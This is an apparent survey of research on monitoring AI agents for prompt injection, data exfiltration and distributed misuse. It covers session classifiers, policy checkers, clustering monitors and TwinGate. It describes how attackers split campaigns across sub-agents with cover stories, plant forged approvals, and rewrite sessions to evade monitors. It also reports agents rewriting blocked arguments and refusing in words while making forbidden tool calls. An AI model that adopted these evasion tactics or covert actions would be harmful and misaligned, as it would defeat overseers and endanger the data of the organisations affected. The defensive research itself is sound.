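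With a random split, the classifier could score well by learning which tools belonged to which task. This helped much less on new tasks, where metadata revealed little because most attacks changed a tool's inputs or outputs while the agent called the same tools in much the same order. A call to read a report and a call to read a password file have the same tool name, and a hash of the arguments doesn't show which path is more sensitive.

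The content of the sessions mattered more than the choice of network. On new tasks, three graph networks reached AUCs of 0.891 to 0.917, and a simple network that ignored the links reached 0.896. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did best with 0.975, using only a summary of each session's content vectors. At its default threshold, it caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions.

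The graph might have contributed more with a better record of where data went between calls. The study links two calls only if the opening characters of a result, or one of its first five words, appear in a later call's arguments. A password halfway down a configuration file would therefore create no link, even if a later call used it.

The data are also confounded, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models but all the attacked ones came from a single model, GLM-4-Flash. The classifier may have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but could not rule out that the content vectors could. On a second dataset, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUC was only 0.784.

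Detection rates also varied by type of attack. One of the graph networks caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 36.8% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. Replacing one file path in an otherwise normal call barely changes its content vector. This is a serious weakness in cases like the DevOps attack, where the wrong destination may be the only visible difference.

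The DevOps attack would be difficult for this classifier even with better training. It examines sessions one at a time, after they end, so any alarm would come after the upload. It also reads only the first 512 characters of each argument or result. An alarm would be statistical evidence that the session resembles attacked sessions more than harmless ones, but it would not identify a broken rule or show what caused the agent's behaviour.

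### Checking authority and the origin of data

AGATE, the September 2026 system behind the earlier example of an access key in a DNS record, relies on written rules. The operator declares which tools the agent may use, which files are protected, and where data may go. Zhang and colleagues designed it to check separately whether someone authorised an action and whether the data involved may go to the chosen destination. The checks use no language model.

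Authority can come from the operator's declaration or from a grant, which is a permission for specific requests. When a person approves a request in the application, AGATE creates a grant for that session, tool and exact set of arguments. Changing the recipient of a payment therefore requires a new approval. By default, the grant expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Operators can also issue grants in advance, with limits on the amount per call and in total.

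Text in a document or memory file can't grant authority. In one test, a memory file contained a false statement that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools declared in advance, AGATE denied the refund request because the application had recorded no such approval. If the operator had broadly permitted the refund tool, the request would have passed the authority check, and only the data check could have blocked it.

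An effect ledger detects repeated actions by grouping requests according to their target, such as a file path or web address, even when their contents differ. A second request to the same target needs another approval, so an attacker can't avoid review by slightly changing the message each time. However, the ledger can interrupt legitimate repeated requests, and it can miss two requests that reach the same result through different targets.

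For the data check, AGATE stores the path of each file the agent reads, along with fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the file's text. Before data crosses a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with these fingerprints and applies the operator's rules for the source and destination. It does this even when the agent has permission to use the tool.

In the DevOps case, AGATE could stop the upload if the outside address was not on the operator's list of trusted destinations. The agent reads the summary just before sending it, so the outgoing text would match a recent source, but a harmless report would match too. To block only the password, AGATE would have to connect it to the configuration file that the agent read on Tuesday. The store holds 20,000 fingerprints, with up to 512 per document, and discards the oldest first. Reading about 40 long documents could therefore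 delete the file's fingerprints before Friday.

The operator also has to decide whose approval counts. If the thief is an authorised user, they can approve the theft themselves when asked for confirmation. AGATE has a setting that accepts only the operator's own permissions, which prevents this but makes the system less flexible.

### What AGATE's tests measured

The paper's 153 attack-chain records cover attacks the researchers ran, including single-step ones, and don't provide a detection rate. For a baseline, the researchers ran 76 of the chains on two platforms without AGATE, for a total of 152 runs. They used another 49 chains, also without AGATE, to compare ways of presenting an attack. Agents carried out the attack in 23 of 52 runs when the text used routine wording and in 12 of 46 when it revealed the attack's story. The scenarios also differed between the two groups, so wording may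 not explain the whole difference.

Tests with AGATE switched on included 12 business scenarios, such as refunds and mailbox maintenance. Zhang and colleagues counted denials under three declarations.

| Tools declared | Authority denials | Data denials |
|---|---|---|
| 22 tools | 5 | 23 |
| Only those listed for the scenario | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

Authority denials stayed at five when the list of declared tools shrank from 22 to those for the scenario, and rose to 11 only when the list was empty. The counts don't measure how many attacks AGATE prevented, since an agent can trigger several denials in one run. The study did not measure how many legitimate tasks the agent could complete with no tools declared.

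In an earlier round, the agent made the targeted business call in 2 of 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE could block calls, and in all 12 on a platform where it could only flag them. The difference can't be credited to AGATE, because an instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's context reached only the second platform.

One of those two calls exposed a weakness in the data check. A memory file contained a forged approval to delete emails permanently. AGATE blocked the agent's first attempt because the arguments matched registered content. The agent then rewrote the arguments, which no longer matched, and AGATE allowed the call to a simulated deletion tool. Translation or paraphrase could defeat the check in the same way. AGATE is designed to decode common formats such as base64, but the tests don't show that this feature was active.

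Legitimate copying causes the opposite error, a false denial. AGATE denied eight calls across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five denials came from ordinary reuse of content, two from confusing files with similar names, and one from correctly applying the data rule. In another test, limiting the check to fields that transmit data removed four false denials, which had occurred because the agent repeated text in a description of its command. That change can't help when the user wants to copy a document.

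Other systems have avoided many of these denials in their own tests. TokenWall, the system in *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026), passed 37 of 38 harmless cases (97.4%) without asking a person to review any. The owner had authorised the changes in those cases, so the figure isn't directly comparable with AGATE's.

A policy checker that reads the dialogue can also interfere with legitimate tasks. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a November study of six assistants, such a checker blocked 20.7% to 57.5% of state-changing calls in adversarial conversations and 18.4% to 38.3% in benign ones. Some of the blocks in benign conversations were justified, but every assistant completed fewer legitimate tasks with the checker. Claude Opus 4.8's score on benign scenarios fell from 92.62 to 84.76.

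An AGATE denial is evidence that a policy was violated, because either the records contained no valid permission or the data matched a source that the rules restrict. An analyst can check both grounds, which AGATE stores for later queries over a graph of events. But the rule may be too broad, as it was for the harmless file tasks, and a violation doesn't show who intended it.

### Comparing an action with the user's request

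A fixed rule can't say whether forwarding an email is part of the current task. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, added a check of the user's intent to a model of past behaviour. The March 2026 version records which tools fetched data before an action and whether each argument came from the user or from that data. It sorts these paths into three graphs:

- **Benign:** paths found only in harmless runs. The system allows them.
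- **Adversarial:** paths found only in attacks. The system blocks them.
- **Ambiguous:** paths found in both. A language model judges the proposed action.

The same model also judges paths that have not occurred before. It receives the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed action, but none of the emails or web pages the agent fetched, so instructions hidden in them can't reach the model directly.

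Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 6,733 runs of banking, Slack, travel and office agents, of which 1,455 were harmless.

| Records used to build the graphs | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 79% | 7–8% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 94.6% | 9.5% |
| None; judge only | 91.0% | 19.0% |

The graphs halved the judge's rate of missed attacks, but the test included all the runs used to build them. When the graphs were built from 100% of the test runs, the system had already processed every test case, including the attacks, and at 50% it had processed half. If, at 50%, it allowed 94.6% of the harmless runs it had already processed, it allowed only about 64% of the new ones, well below the 79% average for all harmless runs.

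The size of the ambiguous group also shows how much attacks and normal work overlap. With complete records, it included 22.6% of the office agent's runs and 70.1% of the Slack agent's. A model of normal sequences has no basis for telling attacks from normal work in this group, however many records it has.

On AgentDojo, a separate prompt-injection benchmark, Agent-Sentry cut attack success against GPT-5-mini from 47.7% to 3.7%. The share of tasks completed fell from 77.3% to 76.3%, and the average time rose from 4.0 to 7.9 seconds. CaMeL, a stricter system that separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks.

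A judge that sees no outside content cannot verify details that come from it. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from their inbox, the judge can confirm that the user wanted a payment but not that the account number is correct. A later version of Agent-Sentry gives the judge a short excerpt of relevant content and checks sensitive arguments against known values from trusted sources. On two public benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs, but the judge again reads text that an attacker may have written.

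When the judge blocks an action, that is evidence that the action departs from the user's request. This resembles a policy violation, with the request as the policy. The judge would be useful if a web page told the DevOps agent to upload a password during an unrelated repair. In the original example, however, the user explicitly asks for the upload. Agent-Sentry assumes that users are trustworthy, so the judge would probably allow it.

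### Showing that outside content caused the action

A mismatch between a request and an action suggests that something redirected the agent, but the agent may have made a mistake. *AgentTracer* (2026) distinguishes methods that trace dependencies or authorisation from those that test which content influenced an action. Testing influence requires a counterfactual comparison with what the agent would have done without that content.

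*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The page contains hidden instructions to create an access token and send it to an outside address. The agent opens the settings, creates the token and builds a web request, all with permitted tools. The paper's method checks whether the harmful action would have happened without the hidden instructions.

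*AttriGuard* (2026) turns this question into a test that runs before each tool call:

1. The agent proposes a call in the usual way.
2. The system makes a copy of the tool results and weakens any influence they have over what the agent does next.
3. The same agent repeats the step with the weakened copy. The user's task and the earlier actions stay the same.
4. If a sufficiently similar call appears again, the original call runs. Otherwise, the system rejects it as a probable injection.

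The quantity of interest is the change in the probability of the call:

effect = P(call | original content) − P(call | weakened content)

A single repeat gives only a rough estimate because the agent's output can vary by chance. Holding the earlier actions fixed helps isolate the current step, but it can hide the influence of earlier ones. For example, if the system misses the GitLab agent opening the token page, creating a token may look like the natural next step even after the hidden text no longer influences the agent.

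Outside content can also cause an action legitimately. When a user asks an agent to follow a maintenance guide, the guide is supposed to determine the next call. Knowing what caused a call doesn't distinguish a correct DNS update from one that leaks an access key, so the defender still needs a rule about the data. The DevOps attack shows the reverse problem. The upload would probably pass AttriGuard's test because the user requested it. The test would correctly find no injection, but the upload would still leak the password.

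Data records are weaker evidence of causation than rerunning the step. A path from a web page to an email shows that information could have passed between them, and similar wording makes this more likely, but the model may have produced the same text from general knowledge. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested NeuroTaint, which looks for influence using direct copying, changes in meaning and counterfactual analysis. In 400 scenarios, it missed 13 cases of real influence and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the misses, the similarity in meaning had become too weak to detect, including two where the content resurfaced in a later session or another agent.

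## Detecting abuse spread over many sessions and accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the computers of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

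To catch a campaign like this, a defender has to identify which sessions are related and then recognise what they do in combination, and can fail at either task.

### How the attackers divided the work

The attackers built a program that broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. One might scan a network for weaknesses, another test whether a password worked, and another sort through a database. The program tracked progress and combined the results. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

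Each sub-agent received a narrow request and a cover story that the operators worked for a legitimate security firm. A session that tested passwords therefore looked like part of an authorised security test. It didn't show that the same people were targeting many organisations at once.

Anthropic writes that each task appeared legitimate in isolation, but some appeared legitimate only if one believed the cover story. In one database operation, Claude extracted password hashes and created a hidden account for later access. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, do similar work, but the session contained no proof that the system's owner had authorized the work.

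The activity's persistence eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several operations per second, faster than any person could type. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to someone. Investigators can see both patterns only by looking at many requests together.

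Anthropic doesn't explain how its investigators connected the sessions. They may have used the notes Claude wrote during the campaign, which listed the services and credentials already found so that work could resume after a break. Whenever a new session loaded those notes, the same text passed through Anthropic's service again.

The investigation came too late to protect the organisations the group had already entered. Anthropic was then developing earlier detection and better ways to investigate distributed operations. The need for both has since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

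### Linking accounts through metadata

Sessions are easy to connect when they share an account, so attackers use many accounts. The September report describes cases of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. Anthropic attributes the largest case to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 850 a day per account, which a busy coding agent could also reach.

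Anthropic looks for related accounts through metadata (information about a request other than its text) and irregular activity. It doesn't list the signals it uses. In the Alibaba case, nearly 5,000 accounts connected through residential internet addresses, used disposable email addresses and paid with virtual cards. Any one of these habits is common among honest customers, but thousands of accounts with the same combination are harder to explain as ordinary use.

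When Anthropic banned that group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require a user to verify their identity.

More than one party can also use the same account. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case had passed on requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three used the same resellers. A criminal group also stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account's history would have mixed the victim's normal work with the thief's. A monitor that adds up suspicious activity by account would attribute the thief's activity to the victim. In the distillation cases, it would divide one campaign into thousands of small pieces.

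Some campaigns also use more than one company's services. In February 2026, Anthropic described networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across its own service and other companies' cloud platforms. These reports cover only campaigns that someone caught, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed or how many honest accounts the same signals would flag.

### Grouping requests by meaning

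If account data doesn't connect two sessions, their content still might. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a paper from May, built a monitor that compares requests from all users as they arrive. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score s_t between 0 and 1. This is the standard monitor, and it looks at one conversation at a time.
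2. A second program converts the same text into an embedding e_t, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares e_t with the centre c_j of each existing cluster of requests and finds the closest one, j* = argmax_j (e_t · c_j). If the similarity is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one, whose centre moves slightly towards it.
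4. The cluster stores the request with its score, removes duplicates and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. If there is enough evidence, another monitor, also a language model, reads the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

A new request gets this second review if it is fairly suspicious by itself, though not enough to be refused outright, or if its cluster has collected at least k entries above a minimum score and their combined score exceeds a second threshold. Suppose k is 3, the minimum is 0.4, the combined threshold is 1.5, and the standard monitor refuses anything above 0.8. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. Each request passes the standard monitor, but together they score 1.65, so the next related request gets a second review.

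The second monitor sees which session each entry came from. It is instructed to treat similar evidence from different sessions as more serious than repetition within one session, and to ignore any instructions in the text it reads, since an attacker may have written them.

The clusters keep the process fast. Comparing each request with the M cluster centres takes work proportional to M, which is much smaller than N, the number of earlier transcripts. Comparing each request with every earlier transcript would take work proportional to N, and regrouping everything from scratch would take work proportional to N².

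### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack to test the monitor. They gave the full goal to a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, which passed disguised subtasks to GPT-5.2 agents, each with a fresh context. The weaker model solved none of ten hard security exercises alone and 36.7% with the agents' help. The monitor received only the GPT-5.2 agents' conversations.

The researchers mixed 50 of these attacks into harmless records of coding agents and web assistants, with either 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. They repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests, and a harmless conversation counted as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

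| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 100 times the traffic, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more of the campaigns for the same number of interruptions, and it needed fewer than half as many interruptions to catch 85% of them. An interruption rate of 1.47% would still mean interrupting about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations.

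The standard monitor caught more than half the campaigns in the simulated traffic, which is better than some of the paper's language suggests. Brown and colleagues call such monitors "structurally blind" to distributed misuse, and in an earlier test theirs caught the attack only about 20% of the time. A campaign counts as caught after a single refusal, so an attacker who sends many requests has to disguise every one.

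A refusal can come too late to stop an attack, so Brown and colleagues also counted the attacker's turns before the first refusal. When the monitor missed an attack, they counted all of its turns. The 99th percentile was 25.4 turns for the stateful monitor at the 85.0% setting and 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. An attacker can do serious damage in 25 turns. Both monitors missed far more than 1% of campaigns, so the two figures reflect misses as well as detection speed.

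The monitor added little delay for about 99% of requests, which needed only the first score and the comparison with clusters. The rest had to wait for the second model.

Three features of the test make it hard to predict performance on a live service. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage had already narrowed as attacks went from about one conversation in 10 to one in 100. The harmless traffic came mainly from ordinary coding and web tasks, so it contained few cases like a security engineer checking a client's network. The second monitor's instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The test also used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, for all the judging, and a newer model might do better in either role.

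### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Brown and colleagues then had a six-person red team attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The team could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, open new accounts, and reset the monitor's memory. They made more than 100,000 attack attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identifiers.

The red team found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster contained enough evidence. The final version therefore checks a set of related clusters instead of only the closest. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and passing only the most suspicious entries to the second monitor reduced this problem.

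Some attackers tried to fool the second monitor by planting fake approvals and fake classifier results in the text it would read. The system caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within a single conversation. The paper gives no comparable total for attacks distributed over accounts, which the monitor was designed to catch. The exercise also shaped the final design, so it isn't an independent test of that design.

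The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People who were refused tended to try variations of the same text from other accounts, and these ended up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. More activity within one conversation improved detection only up to a few thousand tokens.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide the evidence and complete part of a task. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), Sabolić, Basani and colleagues found that clustering stopped most existing iterative attacks, which refine a jailbreak over many attempts. However, adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

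Grouping by meaning would be a poor way to connect the five DevOps sessions, because an audit, a database layout and a post to a monitoring service are different subjects and could easily end up in different clusters. The company can already link the sessions through its own records, since one user opened all five. It still needs a monitor that can recognise the attack in that user's history.

### Reading a long history

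Azarafrooz tested this second task in April with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark that gives the detector sessions already grouped together. It contains 26 attack scenarios, one for each type of attack, and 28 harmless ones. Each attack scenario has 22 to 40 messages, nearly all from separate sessions, and on average about four of those messages carry the attack.

Half of the harmless scenarios are hard benign cases. In some, a long series of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more item. In others, two agents receive matching halves of an instruction.

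The benchmark compared three ways of presenting the history to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- A per-session judge reads one session at a time and flags the scenario if any session breaks the agent's rules.
- A full-log reader gets every message, in order, in a single prompt.
- A memory reader gets up to 50 messages that a separate program has selected as unusual.

To select messages for the third reader, the program first needs an idea of what is normal. A language model reads the agent's rules and writes examples of acceptable messages. The program converts these to vectors and calculates their average μ and their spread Σ. It then scores each real message x:

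s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The score rises with distance from the average, and it rises fastest in directions where acceptable messages vary little. A message enters the memory if its score is above a threshold. If the memory exceeds 50 entries, the program merges the two most similar ones. Claude then reads the entries from most to least unusual.

The per-session judge caught every original attack, so Azarafrooz had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite the flagged sessions. The model could read the judge's objections and had up to six tries per session, but it had to leave web addresses, file paths and tool names unchanged. It got 90 of 113 flagged sessions past the judge.

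| Reader | Attacks caught before rewriting (of 26) | Attacks caught after rewriting (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary cases (of 14) | False alarms, hard benign cases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50-entry memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The full-log reader had more information than either of the others but caught the fewest attacks. One likely explanation is that the rewritten sessions described the work as approved tests or compliance exercises, and a log full of such descriptions made the remaining warning signs look minor. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since the longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window. In six scenarios, the per-session judge still flagged a session, but the full-log reader flagged nothing even though its log included that session.

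The memory reader beat the full log mainly by keeping visible evidence from getting lost. After rewriting, 14 scenarios still had at least one session that looked wrong by itself, and the memory reader caught 13 of them, compared with eight for the full log. It was hardly better at finding attacks that no single session revealed. In the other 12 scenarios, the per-session judge would not flag any session, so a detector has to combine evidence from several. The memory reader caught six of these, compared with five for the full log. (The paper's text also gives the number of these scenarios as 14, but its breakdown of the results supports 12.)

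It is also unclear how much the limit of 50 entries contributed. No attack scenario has more than 40 messages, so none could have filled the memory. Any improvement on these scenarios has to come from dropping normal messages, putting the unusual ones first, or giving Claude different instructions with this input. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the instructions as an open question.

All three readers caught the scenario built on the same pattern as the DevOps attack, even after rewriting. It was among the hardest types to disguise. A request to send a summary of a database configuration to an outside address is hard to phrase as permitted work for an agent that must follow written procedures. A monitor that compares each session with the agent's actual rules may therefore stop some supposedly invisible attacks.

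A model that reviews many sessions together is also a new target for attackers. In some of the benchmark's scenarios, messages that look harmless in their own sessions form an instruction to the reviewer when the log places them next to each other. In others, the attacker adds a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorised drill. If the reviewer withdraws its alarm because of this claim, the benchmark counts the attack as missed, because the claim comes through the same channel as the attack and the reviewer can't verify it.

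These results are suggestive at best. With 26 attacks and 14 cases of each harmless kind, the confidence intervals for the three readers overlap. Claude models did all the judging and rewriting, so the rewritten attacks might work less well against a model from another company. The rewriter practised only against the per-session judge. An attacker who practised against the memory could try to write messages that score as normal and are never stored. Azarafrooz, the sole author, works at Intrinsec AI, a security company that has published a plug-in with a similar memory design.

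### Linking requests without account data

Providers can't always rely on accounts, and general similarity of meaning can miss parts of the same plan. Someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money might ask about overloaded circuits, old wiring and the heat resistance of cables. These questions are fairly close in meaning, but not much closer to each other than to the questions of an honest electrician. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, a paper from April, trained a detector to recognise a shared harmful purpose using only the text of requests. (It is unrelated to TurnGate, the monitor for single conversations.)

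TwinGate has two encoders, small networks that turn text into vectors. One is an existing model that the researchers left unchanged, and its vector s represents the ordinary meaning of a request. They trained the other to produce a vector z that represents its purpose. In training, requests that came from the same harmful goal moved closer together, including the original, undivided request. For a harmful request i, the quantity to minimise is

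L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_(p in P(i)) log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_(j ≠ i) exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ]

P(i) is the set of other requests with the same harmful goal, and τ controls how strongly the closest requests count. The loss falls when z_i is close to the members of P(i) and far from everything else in the batch. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful ones but doesn't pull them towards each other. An ordinary training method that also pulled harmless requests together performed far worse.

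A new request then goes through two checks against the stored requests of all users:

1. If its ordinary meaning is almost identical to that of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision.
2. Otherwise, if its purpose vector is close enough to that of any earlier request, TwinGate blocks it. If not, the request passes.

The first check protects honest users who ask the same common question, since the second check would otherwise count the repetition as evidence of an attack. But the first check would also let through an attacker whose questions all match common, permitted ones.

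The second check works even if the earlier request looked harmless. Training brought requests close together only if they shared a harmful goal, so closeness itself is evidence of such a goal. The first request in an attack normally passes because there is no earlier request to match it with. In a test with one attack per goal, TwinGate first blocked a request at position 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring three matching requests instead of one lowered the share of attacks caught from 77% to 51%.

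Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate on part of a dataset of 3.62 million requests. The dataset included about 8,700 harmful goals and 250,000 harmless ones, and the same language models split both kinds into requests. No goal appeared in both the training and test data. TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of the attacks and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that reread a fixed window of recent requests reached a similar recall only with a false positive rate above 10%.

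The 0.2% isn't comparable with the rates for Brown and colleagues' monitor, because one counts requests and the other counts conversations. If an honest user sends 20 requests and each has an independent 0.2% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is

1 − 0.998^20 ≈ 3.9%

This is in the same range as the 1.47% to 4.30% in the earlier test. The recall figures also differ because the TwinGate test used split-up questions from public safety benchmarks, not agents working on security tasks.

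### How long the history lasts

TwinGate is fast because its two encoders are far smaller than a typical language model. On a server with four A100 GPUs, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, and 99% of its decisions took less than 300 milliseconds. The other systems in the comparison handled about 200 per second or fewer.

Storage is a tighter limit. One 40 GB processor could hold about 6 million earlier requests, and at 7 million the slowest 1% of decisions took more than 840 milliseconds. At 1,700 requests per second, 6 million requests arrive in just under an hour. If an attacker waited longer than that between questions, the system would no longer have the earlier ones stored.

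To extend the history, Sun and colleagues merge similar old requests and delete those that have gone longest without a match. In a test with the parts of each attack spaced as far apart as possible, detection stayed close to its original level when the system kept 25% as many entries as requests, but fell noticeably at 15% and sharply at 10%. At 25%, the history would cover about four hours instead of one, still far less than the five days in the DevOps example. A large provider could add storage, but this would cost money and reduce the privacy of everyone whose requests it keeps.

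### Attackers who know how TwinGate works

Sun and colleagues also ran an automated attacker that could try again after a block. It succeeded on about 99% of its goals without a defence and about 9% with TwinGate. The second figure is lower than would be expected from the recall of 76%, because every failed attempt added to the stored history and made the next one easier to recognise. Rewording each request raised the success rate to 16%. An attacker that used a complete copy of the purpose encoder to push each request away from the blocked ones reached 18%.

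In another test, the attacker tried to make the detector flag honest users by planting altered copies of harmless requests just before the real ones arrived. The false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%, apparently because the altered copies were too different from the originals to match them.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed both the defence and the attacks. The test for unfamiliar attacks was also fairly mild. The language model that split up the requests was not used to train the encoder, but it belonged to the same Qwen3 family as one that was, and a person could divide the work quite differently.

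## What requests reveal and what only action records can add

TwinGate and the clustering monitor search the text of requests for signs of a shared plan. Better models could improve both, but no monitor that reads only requests can find evidence they don't contain. Two papers from 2026 apply the same theorem from information theory to this problem. One concludes that prompts are the best place to look for an attacker's goal, and the other concludes that prompts can't reveal whether separate accounts are working for the same attacker.

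### The case for watching prompts

Azarafrooz points out that a prompt can contain the whole plan for a theft before anything has happened. If a user asks an agent to summarise a configuration file and send the summary to an outside address, a monitor that reads the request can stop the theft, whereas a network log shows the upload only after the data has gone.

The paper adds a mathematical argument. It treats an attack as a chain in which the attacker's goal G shapes the prompt P, the prompt shapes the execution E, and the execution produces the log L:

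G → P → E → L

Mutual information, written I(G; P), measures how much knowing P reduces uncertainty about G. Suppose half the users of an agent want to steal a password and half want to fix a server. A prompt that settles which of the two a user wants carries one bit of information about the goal. A prompt that both kinds of user would write equally often carries none. According to the data processing inequality, information about the start of such a chain can never grow along the way:

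I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

Logs often lose details that were in the request. "Send the weekly report" and "send the password file" may both appear in the log as a 4 KB upload.

The proof shows what the inequality depends on. We can split the information that P and E carry together in two ways:

I(G; P, E) = I(G; P) + I(G; E | P) = I(G; E) + I(G; P | E)

I(G; E | P) is the information about the goal that the execution adds for someone who already knows the prompt. In a true chain it is zero, because the goal can affect the execution only through the prompt. The last term, I(G; P | E), can't be negative, so I(G; P) must be at least as large as I(G; E). The introductory text *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states the same condition, that processing loses information "in the absence of additional information sources", but agents have many such sources.

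### Where the chain breaks

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's goal enters through a web page or a document, while the user's prompt may be ordinary. In that case, the prompt carries no information about the attacker's goal, but the agent's actions may reveal it. The prompt would carry that information if we counted everything that enters the context window as part of it. However, much of that text comes from earlier tool calls, so the defender would have to record part of the execution to have the complete prompt.

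Users also read the last result before writing their next request, so each result can influence what they ask for next. Suppose someone asks an agent to open one settings file and then another. The second request is ordinary troubleshooting if the first file contained nothing useful, but odd if it contained the fault they had described. The prompts are the same in both cases, and only the result between them helps distinguish the two.

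Execution also creates facts that no prompt contains. In session three of the DevOps attack, the user asks the agent to read the database settings, but the request doesn't show that the file contains a live password. A defender needs to know what the agent did as well as what the user wanted. If Y is the outcome, such as whether the password left the company, the relevant chain is P → E → Y. By the same inequality, the execution E carries at least as much information about Y as the prompt P does: I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; P).

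Experiments show that a model can refuse a request in words while making forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules but also called the tools to query and export forbidden clinical data. Even when the operator's instructions told the models to check for authorisation, they refused in words but made a forbidden tool call in 219 cases. The study scored the reply that came after the last tool call, so some models may have fetched the data first and then declined to share it. Either way, a reviewer who read only the conversation would see a refusal and miss the forbidden call, which appears only in the tool log.

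*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a replication on five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model received harmful requests once in plain chat and again with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The model with the lowest rate rarely used tools at all. The second version of each request also named specific tools, so the change in wording may explain part of the gap. Stronger current models may do better, but a defender can't safely infer an agent's actions from how the model answers in chat.

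### Information that a monitor can't use

The inequality compares how much information is present, but a real monitor may extract only some of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. In the standard theory, they carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Decrypting them adds no information in the standard sense but makes the existing information usable, so the data processing inequality fails for usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops this point with a newer measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn. A log entry that plainly names a password file may therefore help a monitor more than an encoded prompt that contains the entire plan.

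*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a real monitor falls short of an ideal one. The monitors it studies read a model's written reasoning to predict something about its output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. An information gap occurs when the monitor misunderstands what the reasoning will lead the model to produce. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output was. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, and they cite cases in which misleading justifications distracted monitors.

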